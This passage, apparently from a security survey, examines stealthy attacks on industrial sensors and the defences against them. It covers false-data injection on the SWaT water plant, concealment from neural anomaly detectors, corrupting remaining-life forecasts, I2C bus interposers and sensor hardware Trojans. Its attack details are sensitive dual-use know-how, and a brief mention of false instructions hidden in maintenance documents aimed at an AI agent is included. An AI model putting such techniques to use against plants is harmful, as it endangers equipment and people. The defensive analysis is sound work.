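*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) tested both methods on SWaT, a room-sized water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. The plant purifies real water in six stages, each with a PLC and a backup.

In one stage, the PLC controls acidity by starting a hydrochloric acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stopping it when the pH falls below 6.95. The team connected their own device to the network between the instruments and the PLC, which was possible because the protocol did not authenticate messages. They then reported a falsely high pH, and the PLC followed its program correctly and kept the pump running. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

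Both tests detected this attack. In a second attack, the pump kept running after commands to stop but reported that it had stopped, and only the cumulative-sum test detected it. That test also detected several random attacks, so its detection rate on these trials would have been 100 per cent.

Urbina and colleagues considered that figure nearly worthless because none of those attacks had tried to avoid the test. They therefore assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just under the threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, but a defender can still measure how far the attacker can push the process in a given time, and how many false alarms the plant must accept to keep that distance small.

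On the acid stage, better models of the process slowed the hidden attacker, but none prevented the attacker from bringing the pH below 5. This took less than three minutes with a linear model and more than five with the most detailed non-linear model.

The second target was a water tank. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to make the reported level rise slowly enough to fall 0.3 metres behind the real one. The team ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. The single-reading test could let a large amount of water spill unless its limit was so tight that it raised false alarms constantly. The cumulative-sum test prevented any spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

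Urbina and colleagues call that rate tolerable. It amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day, which a crew might accept from one tank but not from each of a hundred sensors. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from only eight hours of normal running, or about three false alarms at that rate.

### What the test can miss: a worked example

The same trade-off applies to a temperature sensor on the motor's bearing. Suppose the device takes a reading every ten minutes, and a model predicts the temperature from the motor's load, its speed and the air temperature. The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In normal running, 50 per cent of readings match the prediction, 30 per cent are 1°C off and 20 per cent are 2°C off, so the average residual is 0.7°C. The plant sets τ = 3°C and has to choose an allowance δ of either 1.5°C or 1°C.

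The bearing is now running hot, and an attacker makes it look cooler by keeping the reported temperature a fixed amount below the prediction. If that amount is 3°C and δ = 1.5°C, S rises to 1.5, 3 and then 4.5, and the alarm sounds at the third reading. The table gives the other cases.

| Gap between reading and prediction | Alarm with δ = 1.5°C | Alarm with δ = 1°C |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | third reading | second reading |
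| 2°C | seventh reading | fourth reading |
| 1.5°C | never | seventh reading |
| 1°C | never | never |
| False alarms in normal running | one in about 16 months | one in about 33 hours |

The test can indefinitely miss a gap of up to δ between the reading and the prediction. If S is at zero, an attacker can also make a single reading wrong by as much as δ + τ, or 4.5°C with the higher allowance, provided that later readings stay within δ. These limits assume that the attacker knows the prediction and can set the reading exactly. An attacker who only shifts the signal and leaves its natural scatter in place must shift it slightly less to avoid detection, because the scatter adds to the residual.

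Lowering δ by half a degree reduces the hidden gap by a third, but it makes false alarms more than 350 times as frequent. The calculation treats each reading as independent, but a draught or a hot afternoon can push ten readings in a row the same way. If errors came in runs like this, a real plant would do worse than either figure in the table. A plant should therefore count false alarms in its own records before it chooses δ.

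The bound also depends on the model's inputs. The attacker can't change a prediction based on load, speed and air temperature, because those values come from elsewhere. But if the model predicts each temperature from the last reported one, each false reading shifts the next prediction. The gap can then grow by δ with every reading, so if δ is 1.5°C, it can reach 9°C within an hour.

A second temperature sensor on the same housing helps because the same draught affects both sensors, so the model's errors cancel out when the plant compares the two readings directly. Suppose the two readings normally differ by only a quarter as much as a reading differs from the model's prediction. The plant can then divide δ and τ by four, to 0.375°C and 0.75°C, and still get one false alarm in 16 months. An attacker who controls one sensor can then hide an error of only 0.375°C instead of 1.5°C. Running this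 test alongside the comparison with the model's prediction gives a false alarm roughly every eight months.

Urbina and colleagues found the same effect in data from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They searched the recorded signals for pairs that moved together, then modelled one such pair jointly. At the same false-alarm rate, false values had to be closer to the expected ones to escape detection by the joint model than by separate models of each signal, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

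A second sensor is worth buying only if an attacker can't easily tamper with both. It adds little protection if both cables end in the same unlocked cabinet, where one person can reach them. When two sensors disagree, the plant also needs a third sensor or a technician to determine which reading is false. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can manipulate the process at will while keeping all the residuals, the differences between measured and expected values, at zero.

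The second sensor can measure a different quantity. Lesi and colleagues used readings from other control loops to tell an attack from an ordinary disturbance, such as a side wind acting on a car, and tested their system on a networked motor with speed control. On a factory motor, the second sensor could measure the current drawn or the temperature of the winding.

Checks of this kind only work where the plant has instruments. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) used software to search SWaT's normal records for relations that always hold, for example that a running pump produces flow and a stopped one does not. They intended the relations mainly for vetting training data shared by several plants, but also tested them on SWaT's 35 recorded attacks. Five relations caught 12 of the attacks and nine caught 20. Even carefully chosen relations can miss attacks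 on parts of the process without meters or attacks that stay within the normal noise.

### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

Engineers can train a neural network to reproduce normal sets of readings instead of searching for individual relations. The network is bad at reproducing combinations that don't occur in normal operation, and a large error triggers an alarm. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) examines how well an attacker can hide from such a detector while disturbing the process.

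The experiments used a simulated water network with 43 sensors and data from WADI, a real test system for water distribution with 82 sensors. The attacker intercepted readings on their way from the PLCs to the monitoring computer and tried three methods. The first replayed readings from the same hour on an earlier day. The second used full knowledge of the detector to adjust the most suspicious values step by step. For the third, the attacker knew only the general type of detector and trained a neural network on intercepted normal data to make abnormal readings look normal. The table shows the share of attacked time steps that the detector still flagged.

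| What the attacker changed | Simulated network | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no concealment) | 60% | 68% |
| All sensors, replay | 0% | 7% |
| All sensors, full knowledge | 14% | 7% |
| All sensors, own network | 14% | 31% |
| Sensors of one PLC, replay | 36% | 64% |
| Sensors of one PLC, full knowledge | 34% | 12% |
| Sensors of one PLC, own network | 34% | 36% |

An attacker who can replace every signal doesn't need to know how the detector works, because replaying yesterday's normal readings is enough. Replaying only some of the signals is riskier, because yesterday's level in one tank may not match today's flow into the next. In the simulated network, replaying selected groups of sensors made the detector flag more on average than not concealing the attack at all, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors.

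In the same simulated network, replaying the sensors of a single PLC cut detection from 60 to 36 per cent, probably because those sensors belong to the same part of the process and their old readings still fitted one another. This result comes from Erba and colleagues' own table, but it doesn't fit their conclusion that replay backfires on anyone who controls less than 95 per cent of the signals, so a plant shouldn't count on detecting a partial replay.

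The attackers who trained their own network needed little data. On WADI, 16 hours of normal readings were enough to cut detection to 24 per cent when the attackers could alter all the sensors.

The team also ran the detector live on WADI. They disturbed the plant in five ways, and the detector caught four. When they used either of the two computed methods to hide the disturbances, it caught none. The test favoured the attacker, who could change all the readings, and the team simulated the interception in software. The detector had learned from only 15 hours of normal operation.

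A motor monitor with a single accelerometer is the most vulnerable case in the table because it has no other signal to check a replayed recording against. If the monitor also receives shaft speed and motor current by separate routes, the attack is harder because the recording has to match signals the attacker doesn't control.

### False data in predictions of remaining life

In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) studied models that forecast how long a machine will last, whereas the water experiments concerned alarms about present conditions. They used NASA's simulated records of aircraft engines, in which 21 sensors report once per operating cycle (roughly an hour of flight) until the engine fails. They trained three types of neural network to estimate the remaining cycles.

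The attack changed the readings of three of the 21 sensors from cycle 130, when wear typically becomes noticeable in these engines. Only 37 engines had records that reached that cycle. The altered readings stayed within 0.05 per cent of the true values, well inside the range a simple plausibility check accepts.

Small changes to the sensor readings caused large prediction errors. The typical error of the most accurate network rose from 5.4 cycles to 44 when the false values varied randomly, and to 35 when they had a constant offset. The most sensitive network's error rose from 7.5 cycles to 139. On one engine that was wearing out, two of the networks suddenly predicted around 200 remaining cycles, which could persuade an engineer to cancel maintenance. The third predicted more cycles than a new engine would last, which somebody would probably have noticed. When the attack lasted only 20 cycles,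 the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover, because each one depends on a long series of past readings.

These figures call for some caution because an error of 0.05 per cent is within the normal tolerance of many industrial sensors. If such a small change can throw a forecast off by dozens of cycles, ordinary drift or a replacement sensor could do the same without an attacker. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in these networks at least as much as it shows the power of false data. It also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. When Mode and colleagues varied how many past cycles the best type of network used, the version with the smallest error without an attack was not the most resistant to the attack.

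### Testing the forecast against the wear of the machine

By November 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues had turned to a property that false data can't change. Without a repair, a machine's remaining life doesn't increase, and it falls by at most one cycle for every cycle the machine runs. Their ConfGuard system checks each forecast of remaining life against this rule before a maintenance agent may act on it.

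ConfGuard keeps a history of up to 30 recent forecasts that it has accepted for a machine. It subtracts from each forecast the number of cycles that have passed since it was made, then takes the median of the results. If a new forecast is too far above or below that median, ConfGuard refers the decision to a human planner and leaves the forecast out of the history. The comparison resembles a residual, but it checks the model's output rather than the sensor's reading.

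The main test used 10,196 forecasts for 100 engines from the same NASA collection. The attack added a fixed, precomputed pattern to the sensor data, which lowered the forecast by 65 cycles on average. Without a defence, it turned 70 per cent of the forecasts for healthy engines into calls for immediate maintenance. With ConfGuard, the figure was 0.6 per cent, and the system sent 2.7 per cent of undisturbed forecasts to a human.

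Two older defences did about as well as ConfGuard against this fixed attack. A statistical detector of unusual sensor data stopped it completely, and a network trained on attacked examples let through 3.7 per cent. When the attacker knew the defence and adapted to it, the detector failed on 50 per cent of healthy forecasts and the trained network on 49 per cent. ConfGuard failed on 4.6 per cent when such an attacker had a single attempt. An adapting attacker can change sensor data freely within a statistical threshold, whereas ConfGuard limits how far the forecast itself can move in one step.

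Making a failing engine look healthy is the more dangerous attack, and the evidence on defending against it is weaker. On the main test set, ConfGuard left an attacker with one attempt no way to do this, while a fixed range of permitted values left a way in 15 per cent of critical cases. But the network's forecasts were hard to raise anyway, since the attack could typically raise one by 9 cycles and lower it by 67. Mode and colleagues had seen large upward jumps with the same kind of data, so whether false data works better at raising or lowering forecasts seems to depend on the model and the attack, and a plant would have to test its own model.

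Results were less clear-cut on harder data. For engines with six operating conditions and two types of fault, ConfGuard reduced the share of critical cases open to attack from 81 to 10 per cent. On real data from a compressed-air unit of the Porto metro, it reduced the share from 50 to 18 per cent, but sent 7.5 per cent of normal forecasts to a human, above the target of 5 per cent. The metro data contained only two failures, too few to calibrate the system properly.

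A second part of ConfGuard compares the urgency the agent chose with the urgency a fixed rule derives from the forecast. This protects against false instructions hidden in maintenance documents, but when used alone against the sensor attack, it raised the rate of harmful decisions from 54 to 88 per cent. This happened because the rule used the same false forecast and overrode the agent's cautious requests for an inspection. With both parts together, the rate was 12 per cent.

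ConfGuard doesn't stop an attacker who shifts the forecast gradually. It checks each step separately and adds every accepted forecast to the history, so the reference shifts too. In the worst case that Arunkumar and colleagues calculated, this led to false calls for maintenance in 64 per cent of healthy cases. Resetting the reference at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced that to 48 per cent, but doing so every 50 cycles brought no improvement. The researchers suggest treating a long run of small steps in one direction as a warning in itself, which is the idea behind the cumulative sum.

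An attacker who only wants to flood the human planners with doubtful cases has an easier task. Arunkumar and colleagues made the sensor data look wrong all the time, which forced the system to hand 96 per cent of decisions to the planners. Their only defence against this is that the flood is easy to notice.

The method needs a forecast in cycles or days, so it can't protect a model that only labels vibration as healthy or faulty. The team also didn't test any of the physical changes described at the start of this section. Judging by its rule, ConfGuard should catch a worn motor's sensor being moved to a healthy motor, because the forecast would jump upwards. It would miss a sensor that had been on the wrong motor since monitoring began, because the history would be consistent even though it belonged to another machine. It would also miss a recording of the motor in good condition, connected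 before the bearing begins to wear, because forecasts are capped at 125 cycles and a healthy machine may stay at that cap for a long time. A technician could uncover both by measuring the motor directly with a handheld vibration meter.

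## Hardware inserted between sensor and processor: the SentryBus study

An attacker who inserts hardware into the sensor bus can falsify readings without touching the motor, the transducer or the device's software. In the SentryBus study of August 2026, More and colleagues described what an attacker could do from each position on the bus and where evidence of an attack should appear, but they had not yet run any attacks.

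### How a reading crosses the bus

I2C uses two wires, one for data and one for a clock signal that times each bit. All the devices on the bus share both wires. In *A Basic Guide to I2C*, an introduction from Texas Instruments, Wu describes reading one register of a voltage converter. In this example, the converter sends back two bytes that form the number 17,600, which the processor's software converts to 2.2 volts.

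After each byte, the receiver sends one bit to acknowledge it. This shows that the byte arrived, but not who sent it or whether it is correct. The address doesn't prove identity either, because any device that answers to it at the right moment is accepted as the sensor. If an attacker changes only the highest "one" in Wu's number to a zero, the software computes 0.152 volts, and the rest of the exchange looks normal. Some sensors add a checksum to catch electrical noise, but calculating it requires no secret, so an attacker can produce a matching checksum for false data.

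Both wires rest at a high voltage, which represents a one. Any device can pull a wire low to send a zero, but no device can push it high while another holds it low. This rule largely determines what an attacker can do without cutting the link.

### Five positions for an attacker

More and colleagues distinguish five positions by how the attacker connects to the bus.

| Position | What the attacker can do |
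|---|---|
| Interposer | Change, replace, replay, delay or withhold the sensor's replies |
| Command-modifying interposer | Change the processor's commands to the sensor, for example its sampling rate |
| Parallel controller, an extra device on the same wires | Send its own commands, cause collisions or keep the bus busy |
| Replacement sensor | Answer at the genuine sensor's address with other data |
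| Compromised host, meaning altered software on the processor | Change the sensor's settings or alter values in memory |

One interposer could change both replies and commands. More and colleagues treat these as separate roles because the two kinds of change leave evidence on opposite sides of the interposer.

A parallel controller is easier to install because the original connection stays intact, but it can't reliably change a reply. The genuine sensor is sending at the same moment, and the controller can only turn ones into zeros, so it can't produce most plausible false values. It could force every reading to zero by holding the data wire low, but that would look like a dead sensor.

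A device connected in parallel can still send commands while the bus is idle. In *CONFUSENSE*, a study of drones, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues attached a device that listened for the processor's regular reads. Between two reads, it acted as the controller and ordered the motion sensor to suspend measurement. The sensor stayed suspended after a single message. The team also used radio interference from ten centimetres away to change a command on the wires. Interference can turn a zero into a one as well, which a parallel device can't do.

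When suspended, some sensor models stopped sending data, while others kept reporting a constant value. The flight software accepted one such constant even though it was outside the sensor's range. The team then simulated one-second attacks, with 11 flights for each kind of failure. The drone's failsafe landed it every time when the sensor repeated its last reading, but never triggered when readings stopped, and all 11 of those flights crashed. A motor monitor has more time to react than a drone, but its owner should still find out what the software does when readings stop, because a monitor that keeps displaying the last healthy result would hide the attack.

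More and colleagues conclude that any delay or replay must come from an interposer or from altered software on the processor, because an ordinary sensor only sends data when the processor requests it. The sensor they used also can't slow down a transfer, since its clock connection only receives. Some other I2C devices can, by holding the clock wire low when they need more time, and the I2C standard sets no limit on how long (Texas Instruments, 2022). Plant operators therefore need to know which kind of sensor they have before they treat a slow reply as a sign of tampering. Old samples aren't necessarily a sign of tampering either, because the test sensor's queue holds up to 32 of them.

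### Seven manipulations and where they leave evidence

With an interposer in place, the bus has two halves. Investigators can look for evidence on the sensor side, on the host side (between interposer and processor), in the processor's memory, and in the telemetry, the messages the device sends out. For an attack *a*, More and colleagues write the result as an observability vector:

O(a) = ⟨o_S, o_H, o_M, o_T⟩

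Each entry records whether evidence appears at that point and how early. The subscripts stand for sensor side, host side, memory and telemetry. The SentryBus detector uses only host-side evidence, because a monitor that a plant could realistically install would sit next to the processor. In the laboratory, evidence from the other three points establishes what really happened.

| Manipulation | What happens | Where evidence should first appear |
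|---|---|---|
| Injection | The attacker adds a forged exchange | Host side |
| Modification | The attacker changes the data but keeps the address and length | Host side or memory |
| Replay | The attacker repeats an earlier recording | Possibly nowhere, if well synchronised |
| Timing and availability | The attacker delays or withholds readings | Host side |
| Configuration and queue | The attacker changes the sensor's settings or makes it resend old samples | Sensor side |
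| Removal | The attacker disconnects the sensor | Host side |
| Same-address substitution | Another device answers in the sensor's place | Possibly nowhere, if the imitation is good |

The right-hand column follows from how I2C works and does not report results. Two examples with invented numbers show what the column means in practice by contrasting a changed reply with a changed command.

Suppose the motor's bearing is at 92°C and an interposer changes the sensor's reply to 71°C. The sensor side carries 92, while the host side, the memory and the telemetry all carry 71. An investigator with probes on both sides would see the difference. A monitor on the host side would record an exchange with the right address and length and a temperature typical of a healthy bearing. More and colleagues count the evidence as visible there because the false bytes pass that point. But the monitor can detect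 that they are false only if the interposer also disturbs the timing or the pattern of the values. Otherwise, the plant has to rely on residual tests against other measurements.

Suppose the processor sends the accelerometer a command to take 3,200 readings per second, and the interposer changes it to 1,600. The false command appears only on the sensor side of the interposer, while the host side carries the correct one. The readings that follow are genuine, but the model still processes them as if they were taken 3,200 times per second. Shocks that occur 100 times per second therefore seem to occur 200 times per second, and the model may no longer recognise them as bearing damage.

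The host can detect this only indirectly, because a batch of 1,024 readings takes 0.64 seconds to collect instead of 0.32. A monitor would notice the delay if it timed the batches. The attacker could hide the delay by sending each reading twice, but then the shocks would again seem to come 100 times per second, which largely undoes the attack. If the processor read the setting back, it would detect a command sent by a parallel controller but not one sent by an interposer, which can answer with the setting the processor expects.

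### What the bench measurements found

More and colleagues built their test bench around a pulse and blood-oxygen sensor of the kind used in wearable devices. One microcontroller read the sensor 50 times per second, and another served as the interposer. They planned to add a motion sensor, which would have been more like a motor monitor, but had not yet done so.

The SentryBus study first measured how much the interposer slows a reading when it passes the data on unchanged. The median reading took 935.4 microseconds with a direct connection and 943.3 with the interposer. The typical difference was 7.9 microseconds, or 0.842 per cent of the reading time. The largest difference was about 0.87 per cent, although the paper presents the median of 0.842 per cent as an upper bound. The interval between readings stayed at 20 milliseconds, and the average values on the two sides agreed to within one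 unit of the sensor's scale.

With a direct connection, the duration of a reading had a standard deviation of only 0.05 microseconds. The interposer added a delay more than 150 times as long and made the variation about 40 times greater. An instrument that timed each reading this precisely could have detected the interposer on this bench, even though the data were unchanged. These figures are more encouraging for a defender than More and colleagues' conclusion that an interposer can be practically transparent to the processor.

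A plant could do this only if it had timed the same device before anyone tampered with it. It would also need to know how much the duration changes with temperature, new firmware or a replacement sensor. The bench tests, which took 497 readings per condition, didn't cover those changes. An attacker might also build a faster interposer. In their planned trials, More and colleagues will compare attacks mainly with the harmless interposer, so that the detector can't succeed just by recognising the extra hardware. This is a fair way to study manipulation, but a maintenance team would want to find the hardware even if it wasn't changing anything.

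The interposer read the sensor about 170 times per second on its own schedule and answered each request from the processor with the latest stored sample, which was up to 5.9 milliseconds old. This delay hardly matters for a pulse sensor, or for a bearing temperature that the device reads every ten minutes. But the vibration recordings used in BearingNAS contain 12,000 readings per second, about 70 for each one the interposer took, so this interposer could not have passed on such a waveform or altered it convincingly.

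The bus on the bench was also too slow for 12,000 readings per second. At two bytes per reading, that rate needs at least 216,000 bits per second, more than twice the bus's speed. Sensors this fast need a quicker version of I2C or another bus such as SPI, which has a separate data wire for each direction. More and colleagues left SPI for later work.

The SentryBus study logged the device's telemetry for 6,304 seconds, or an hour and three-quarters, to find out whether normal operation is steady enough to serve as a reference. The device never restarted and its clock never jumped backwards. The study reports a steady 50 lines per second, but the log contains only 295,060 lines, or 46.8 per second. Either some lines are missing or the log covers less time than stated. The test also provides little evidence about timing on the bus, because the log recorded only what the device sent out.

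In another test, the detector raised an alarm for the wrong reason. The team compared a recording made with the harmless interposer to a clean recording from a different session, and the detector flagged all 16 segments. It did so because the light falling on the sensor differed between the sessions, and the detector measures, among other things, how readings change from one to the next. In one session, 0.3 per cent of consecutive readings were identical, and in the other, 28.3 per cent were. The detector's timing measures showed no deviation, even though the interposer was delaying every reading.

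A vibration monitor would probably have the same problem whenever the motor's load changed. More and colleagues therefore require a clean reference recording from the same session as each attack. This is easy in a laboratory, where the researchers decide when the attack starts, but in a factory, an implant fitted overnight would already affect the reference recording made the next morning.

Under some conditions, the study's low-cost logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, stopped recording after about half a second or 1.8 seconds without reporting an error. A technician who uses one to check a suspicious bus should compare the length of the recording with the time requested.

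The team had not run any of the seven manipulations, so SentryBus has no detection rate and none of its observability vectors contains measurements. The team also could not observe the processor's memory on the bench. The paper was a manuscript submitted to a conference, and no later version with attack results seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Even if trials succeed, an interposer that reproduces the sensor's timing and electrical behaviour closely enough may escape any monitor on the host side. More and colleagues intend SentryBus for laboratory and forensic use, as a complement to sensors that authenticate their data. Venkataramani and Rekhi (2026), in *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems*, propose that several components watch a bus and pool their observations to identify a compromised one. On a sensor link, this would help against an interposer only if at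 least one component sat on the sensor side, because those on the host side would all see the same false data.

### What TPM Genie had already shown

Working interposers existed before SentryBus. In *TPM Genie*, Boone (2018) built one for the I2C link between a computer and its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records which software the computer started. On many computers, the TPM sits on a small card in a socket. Boone estimates that a practised attacker could remove the card, insert the interposer and plug the card back in within seconds.

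During start-up, each piece of software calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the next piece and sends it to the TPM. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds, so malicious software can't later set the record to a value of its choice. Boone's interposer replaced hashes in transit to the chip. An attacker could therefore alter the start-up software and substitute the hash of the original. The TPM would then sign a record of a clean start-up, which would defeat attestation, the signed evidence a device gives about the software it is running.

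Boone also used the interposer to crash the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by changing a length field in one of the chip's replies. The project found about 30 memory errors of this type in the software that handles TPM replies. The same mistake is less likely in a simple sensor read, where the processor decides how many bytes to collect, but software that accepts a length from the sensor could have it.

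TPMs already had a defence that ordinary sensors lack. The computer and the chip can use a shared secret to calculate a code that they attach to each message, so that the recipient can detect any change. The specification made this code optional for many commands, and the developers of the software Boone examined had left it out wherever they could. An interposer could also substitute its own key for the chip's, and Boone found no driver that checked the chip's certificate before using the key.

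Linux now uses such codes for all of the kernel's own exchanges with the TPM, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security*. The first key is still a weak point. The kernel doesn't know in advance which TPM belongs to the machine, so it has to accept the first key it receives, according to the notes to an August 2025 kernel patch on Patchew. Other software can check that key against the manufacturer's certificate once the system is running. A failed check reveals the interposer, but by then it may have copied any secrets used during start-up. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 talk at the firmware conference OSFC, put the cost of equipment for such attacks on modern servers at under 30 dollars.

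Adding authentication to a sensor would raise the same problem of how to give the processor the right key. The plant could solve it by pairing the sensor and processor at installation, as long as it trusts the installer and repeats the pairing when it replaces a failed sensor. Boone's advice on construction includes soldering the chip to the board, covering it with resin and burying the connections inside the circuit board. This is harder to apply to a bearing sensor at the end of a cable, which needs a connector so that technicians can replace it.

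### Current loops and cameras

Many industrial sensors report a measurement as an electric current instead of using a digital bus. The current is usually between 4 and 20 milliamperes, and the ends of that range represent the lowest and highest values. An attacker can insert hardware into this current loop too, and it only has to supply a different current. The loop has no addresses, commands or queues, so most of the features that SentryBus measures don't exist there. If a converter further along turns the false current into numbers and sends them over I2C, the bus traffic is entirely genuine, and all four entries of the observability vector could be empty unless the value itself looked wrong. More and colleagues acknowledge that recording digital signals doesn't reveal analog waveforms. A second measurement of the same process is more useful here than a bus monitor.

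Cameras produce far too much data for I2C. At its standard speed, one uncompressed 2.35-megapixel image would take about three and a half minutes to send. Many small camera modules do receive settings such as exposure over I2C, so a changed command could spoil their images, but the modules send the images over a faster connection. Industrial cameras often send images over Ethernet using the GigE Vision standard.

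*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes an attack on a GigE Vision camera on a test car. The attack software could pause the camera and send a complete fake image, or send a few false packets just before the genuine ones arrived. The second method changed less than 10 per cent of the image, but an object-recognition model still detected a stop sign that wasn't there. On an inspection line, the same method could paste an image of a sound weld over that of a cracked one.

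Checks on packet numbers, timestamps, colours and movement caught simple attacks but missed more careful ones. Peri and Wool did much better by randomly changing each image's width by a few pixels. A fake image prepared for the wrong width came out distorted, so the model didn't recognise the sign and the mismatch revealed the attack. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2 per cent chance of showing a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while the car takes about 2.5 seconds to stop.

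Their attacker had no physical access and worked from another computer on the car's network. Factory cameras can also be vulnerable to this kind of attack. Nozomi Networks found that weak authentication in a Cognex smart camera lets someone on the same network segment intercept its traffic and take control of it.

The random-width defence may not work against an interposer in the camera's cable. Peri and Wool assumed that the attacker couldn't intercept the commands sent to the camera or alter an image in the moment before it arrived. An interposer would carry those commands along with the images, so it could learn each new width, and fast enough hardware could adjust the fake image to match.

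## Sensors altered before or during maintenance: the SenTrojan study

Searching for an interposer between sensor and processor won't reveal changes to the sensor itself. In the SenTrojan study, Wang and colleagues altered the analog circuitry of commercial sensors, before the analog-to-digital converter. The processor still receives a correctly formatted message from the expected sensor.

### Trigger and payload

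A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which determines when it becomes active, and a payload, which determines what it then does. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes triggers that respond to several signals occurring together from those that respond to a sequence of events, often using a counter. In both cases, the attacker picks a condition that normal use and production tests are very unlikely to produce. Wang and colleagues give the example of one particular input of 1,024 random bits. There are 2^1024 possible inputs of that length, so testers could try only a negligible fraction of them.

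Most research on Trojans concerns digital chips. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) replaced the digital counter with an analog component that accumulates charge, but an attacker still had to run a specially written program on the processor to activate it. An attacker can activate SenTrojan without a program, using light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves that enter through the sensor's normal opening, its wiring or a small extra detector hidden in the circuit. Once the altered sensor is on the motor, anyone nearby with the right equipment can activate it without a login or a network connection.

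The payload can make the sensor report a fixed false value, follow a changing signal that the attacker sends, or stop working. In one test of disabling the sensor, a deliberate short circuit heated part of it to more than 170°C, and the sensor didn't recover when the team restarted it.

### Added logic or exaggerated flaws

The first of SenTrojan's two designs adds a small monitoring circuit beside the sensor's signal path. The circuit draws almost no current from that path, so the readings hardly change while the Trojan is dormant. It checks the strength or frequency of the incoming signal, or several such features in a set order. In most versions, the signal must also last longer than a brief factory test to activate the Trojan. An electronic switch then replaces the sensor's output with a preset voltage and stays in that position after the attacker has left.

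Restarting the sensor ends this kind of false reading. That limits the attack but also helps conceal it, because technicians often restart a faulty device first. If the readings return to normal, they may assume the problem was a temporary glitch.

The other design has no monitoring circuit. The attacker chooses or adjusts components to exaggerate an imperfection the sensor already has. An amplifier, for example, can't output a voltage outside a certain range, so it cuts off the peaks of a signal that is too strong. Normally it cuts the top and bottom equally, which leaves the average unchanged. If the attacker makes it cut one side sooner, a strong, rapid signal shifts the average, and after filtering, the sensor reports a steady change that never happened. Ordinary signals are too weak to reach the limit, so they pass through unaltered.

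The logic-based design works on many types of sensor, but it needs 11 to 15 small added parts and sometimes an extra light detector or microphone. The effect-based design needs at most one added part. In one temperature sensor, the team changed only the length of the wires. Wang and colleagues expect that an investigator who found such a change would mistake it for a manufacturing defect or an attempt to save money. However, the effect-based design gives the attacker less control. The sensor must have a suitable weakness, and the false reading lasts only as long as the attacker keeps sending the signal.

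### How the altered sensors performed

Wang and colleagues tried to trigger each sensor 50 times.

| Sensors | Design | Trigger | Successful attempts | Check for accidental triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three light sensors | Logic | Laser light | 82, 98 and 100% | 72 hours of monitoring |
| Two temperature sensors | Logic | Light on an added detector | 96 and 100% | Heating from 20 to 80°C |
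| Two microphones | Logic | Ultrasound | 96 and 98% | Ten hours of recorded household sound |
| Two infrared sensors and one pressure sensor | Logic | Ultrasound on an added microphone | 94, 96 and 96% | Four hours at an office door (infrared) |
| One microphone | Effect | Ultrasound | 100% | Ten hours in a laboratory and an office |
| Two accelerometers | Effect | Audible sound | 98 and 100% | Ten-second recordings at nine angles, five times each |
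| One temperature sensor | Effect | Radio interference | 96% | Five measurements at each of ten temperatures |

The average success rate was 96.4 per cent. The study counts 14 sensors based on six sensing principles, but one microphone model appears twice because it was tested with both designs. Nine of 50 attempts failed on the light sensor with the lowest success rate because its casing weakened the laser beam.

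While the Trojans were dormant, the sensors' output was more than 97 per cent similar to that of unmodified sensors. Drift, background noise and response time each differed by less than 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that routine tests would miss such differences because commercial sensors have specified errors of up to about 5 per cent. Their argument is less convincing for temperature sensors. The least similar sensor was a PT100, a platinum thermometer common in industry, whose readings were off by an average of 2.2 per cent. At 80°C, that would be an error of almost 1.8°C, which a careful calibration should find.

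The 5 per cent figure also leaves out power consumption, which differed by more than 10 per cent in four of the 14 cases. The two accelerometers had the largest differences, at about 16 per cent, although they carried the effect-based design, which is meant to be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues reply that power consumption also varies in normal use. A microphone can draw more than twice as much power when there is sound as when there is silence. To use power as a check, a plant would have to measure the suspect sensor and a trusted one under the same conditions.

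The accelerometers are the closest match to the motor monitor, but the team used them to measure tilt. Sound shifted the reported angle by up to 159 degrees on one accelerometer and 26 on the other. The team counted an attempt as successful if the result was within 20 per cent of a reference value. A steady shift would probably have little effect on a model that detects the regular shocks of a damaged bearing. The team didn't test whether a Trojan could hide or imitate those shocks.

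A false temperature is a more realistic threat to a motor. Radio interference lowered the altered sensor's reading by up to 11.6°C and raised it by up to 27.1°C, compared with 2.2°C and 5.6°C before the sensor was altered. A residual test would immediately detect a sudden drop of 11.6°C, but the attacker can weaken the interference to stay below the alarm threshold.

Most of the tests took place at short range. The team triggered the light sensors from one metre away and the microphones from 20 centimetres. At 5.1 metres, the longest distance they report, ultrasound silenced an altered microphone. The same signal silenced an unmodified microphone of the same model only within half a metre. A laser can reach further, but the attacker has to aim it precisely and others may see it, while audible sound needs no careful aim but will be heard by people nearby. A machine operator can easily get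 within a metre of a motor, but pointing a laser at it would look unusual.

No Trojan of either design was triggered by accident in the tests. But by a common statistical rule of thumb, a test that records no events is still consistent with a true rate as high as about three events per test period. For the light sensors, that would be one false trigger a day. Each accelerometer was recorded for only seven and a half minutes in total, so its rate could be as high as one every two and a half minutes. None of the tests took place in a factory, where running machines produce sound in the range that triggered the accelerometers. Accidental triggering matters to the attacker because a sensor that misbehaves every time a nearby press starts up will soon be removed and inspected.

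### Who could install one

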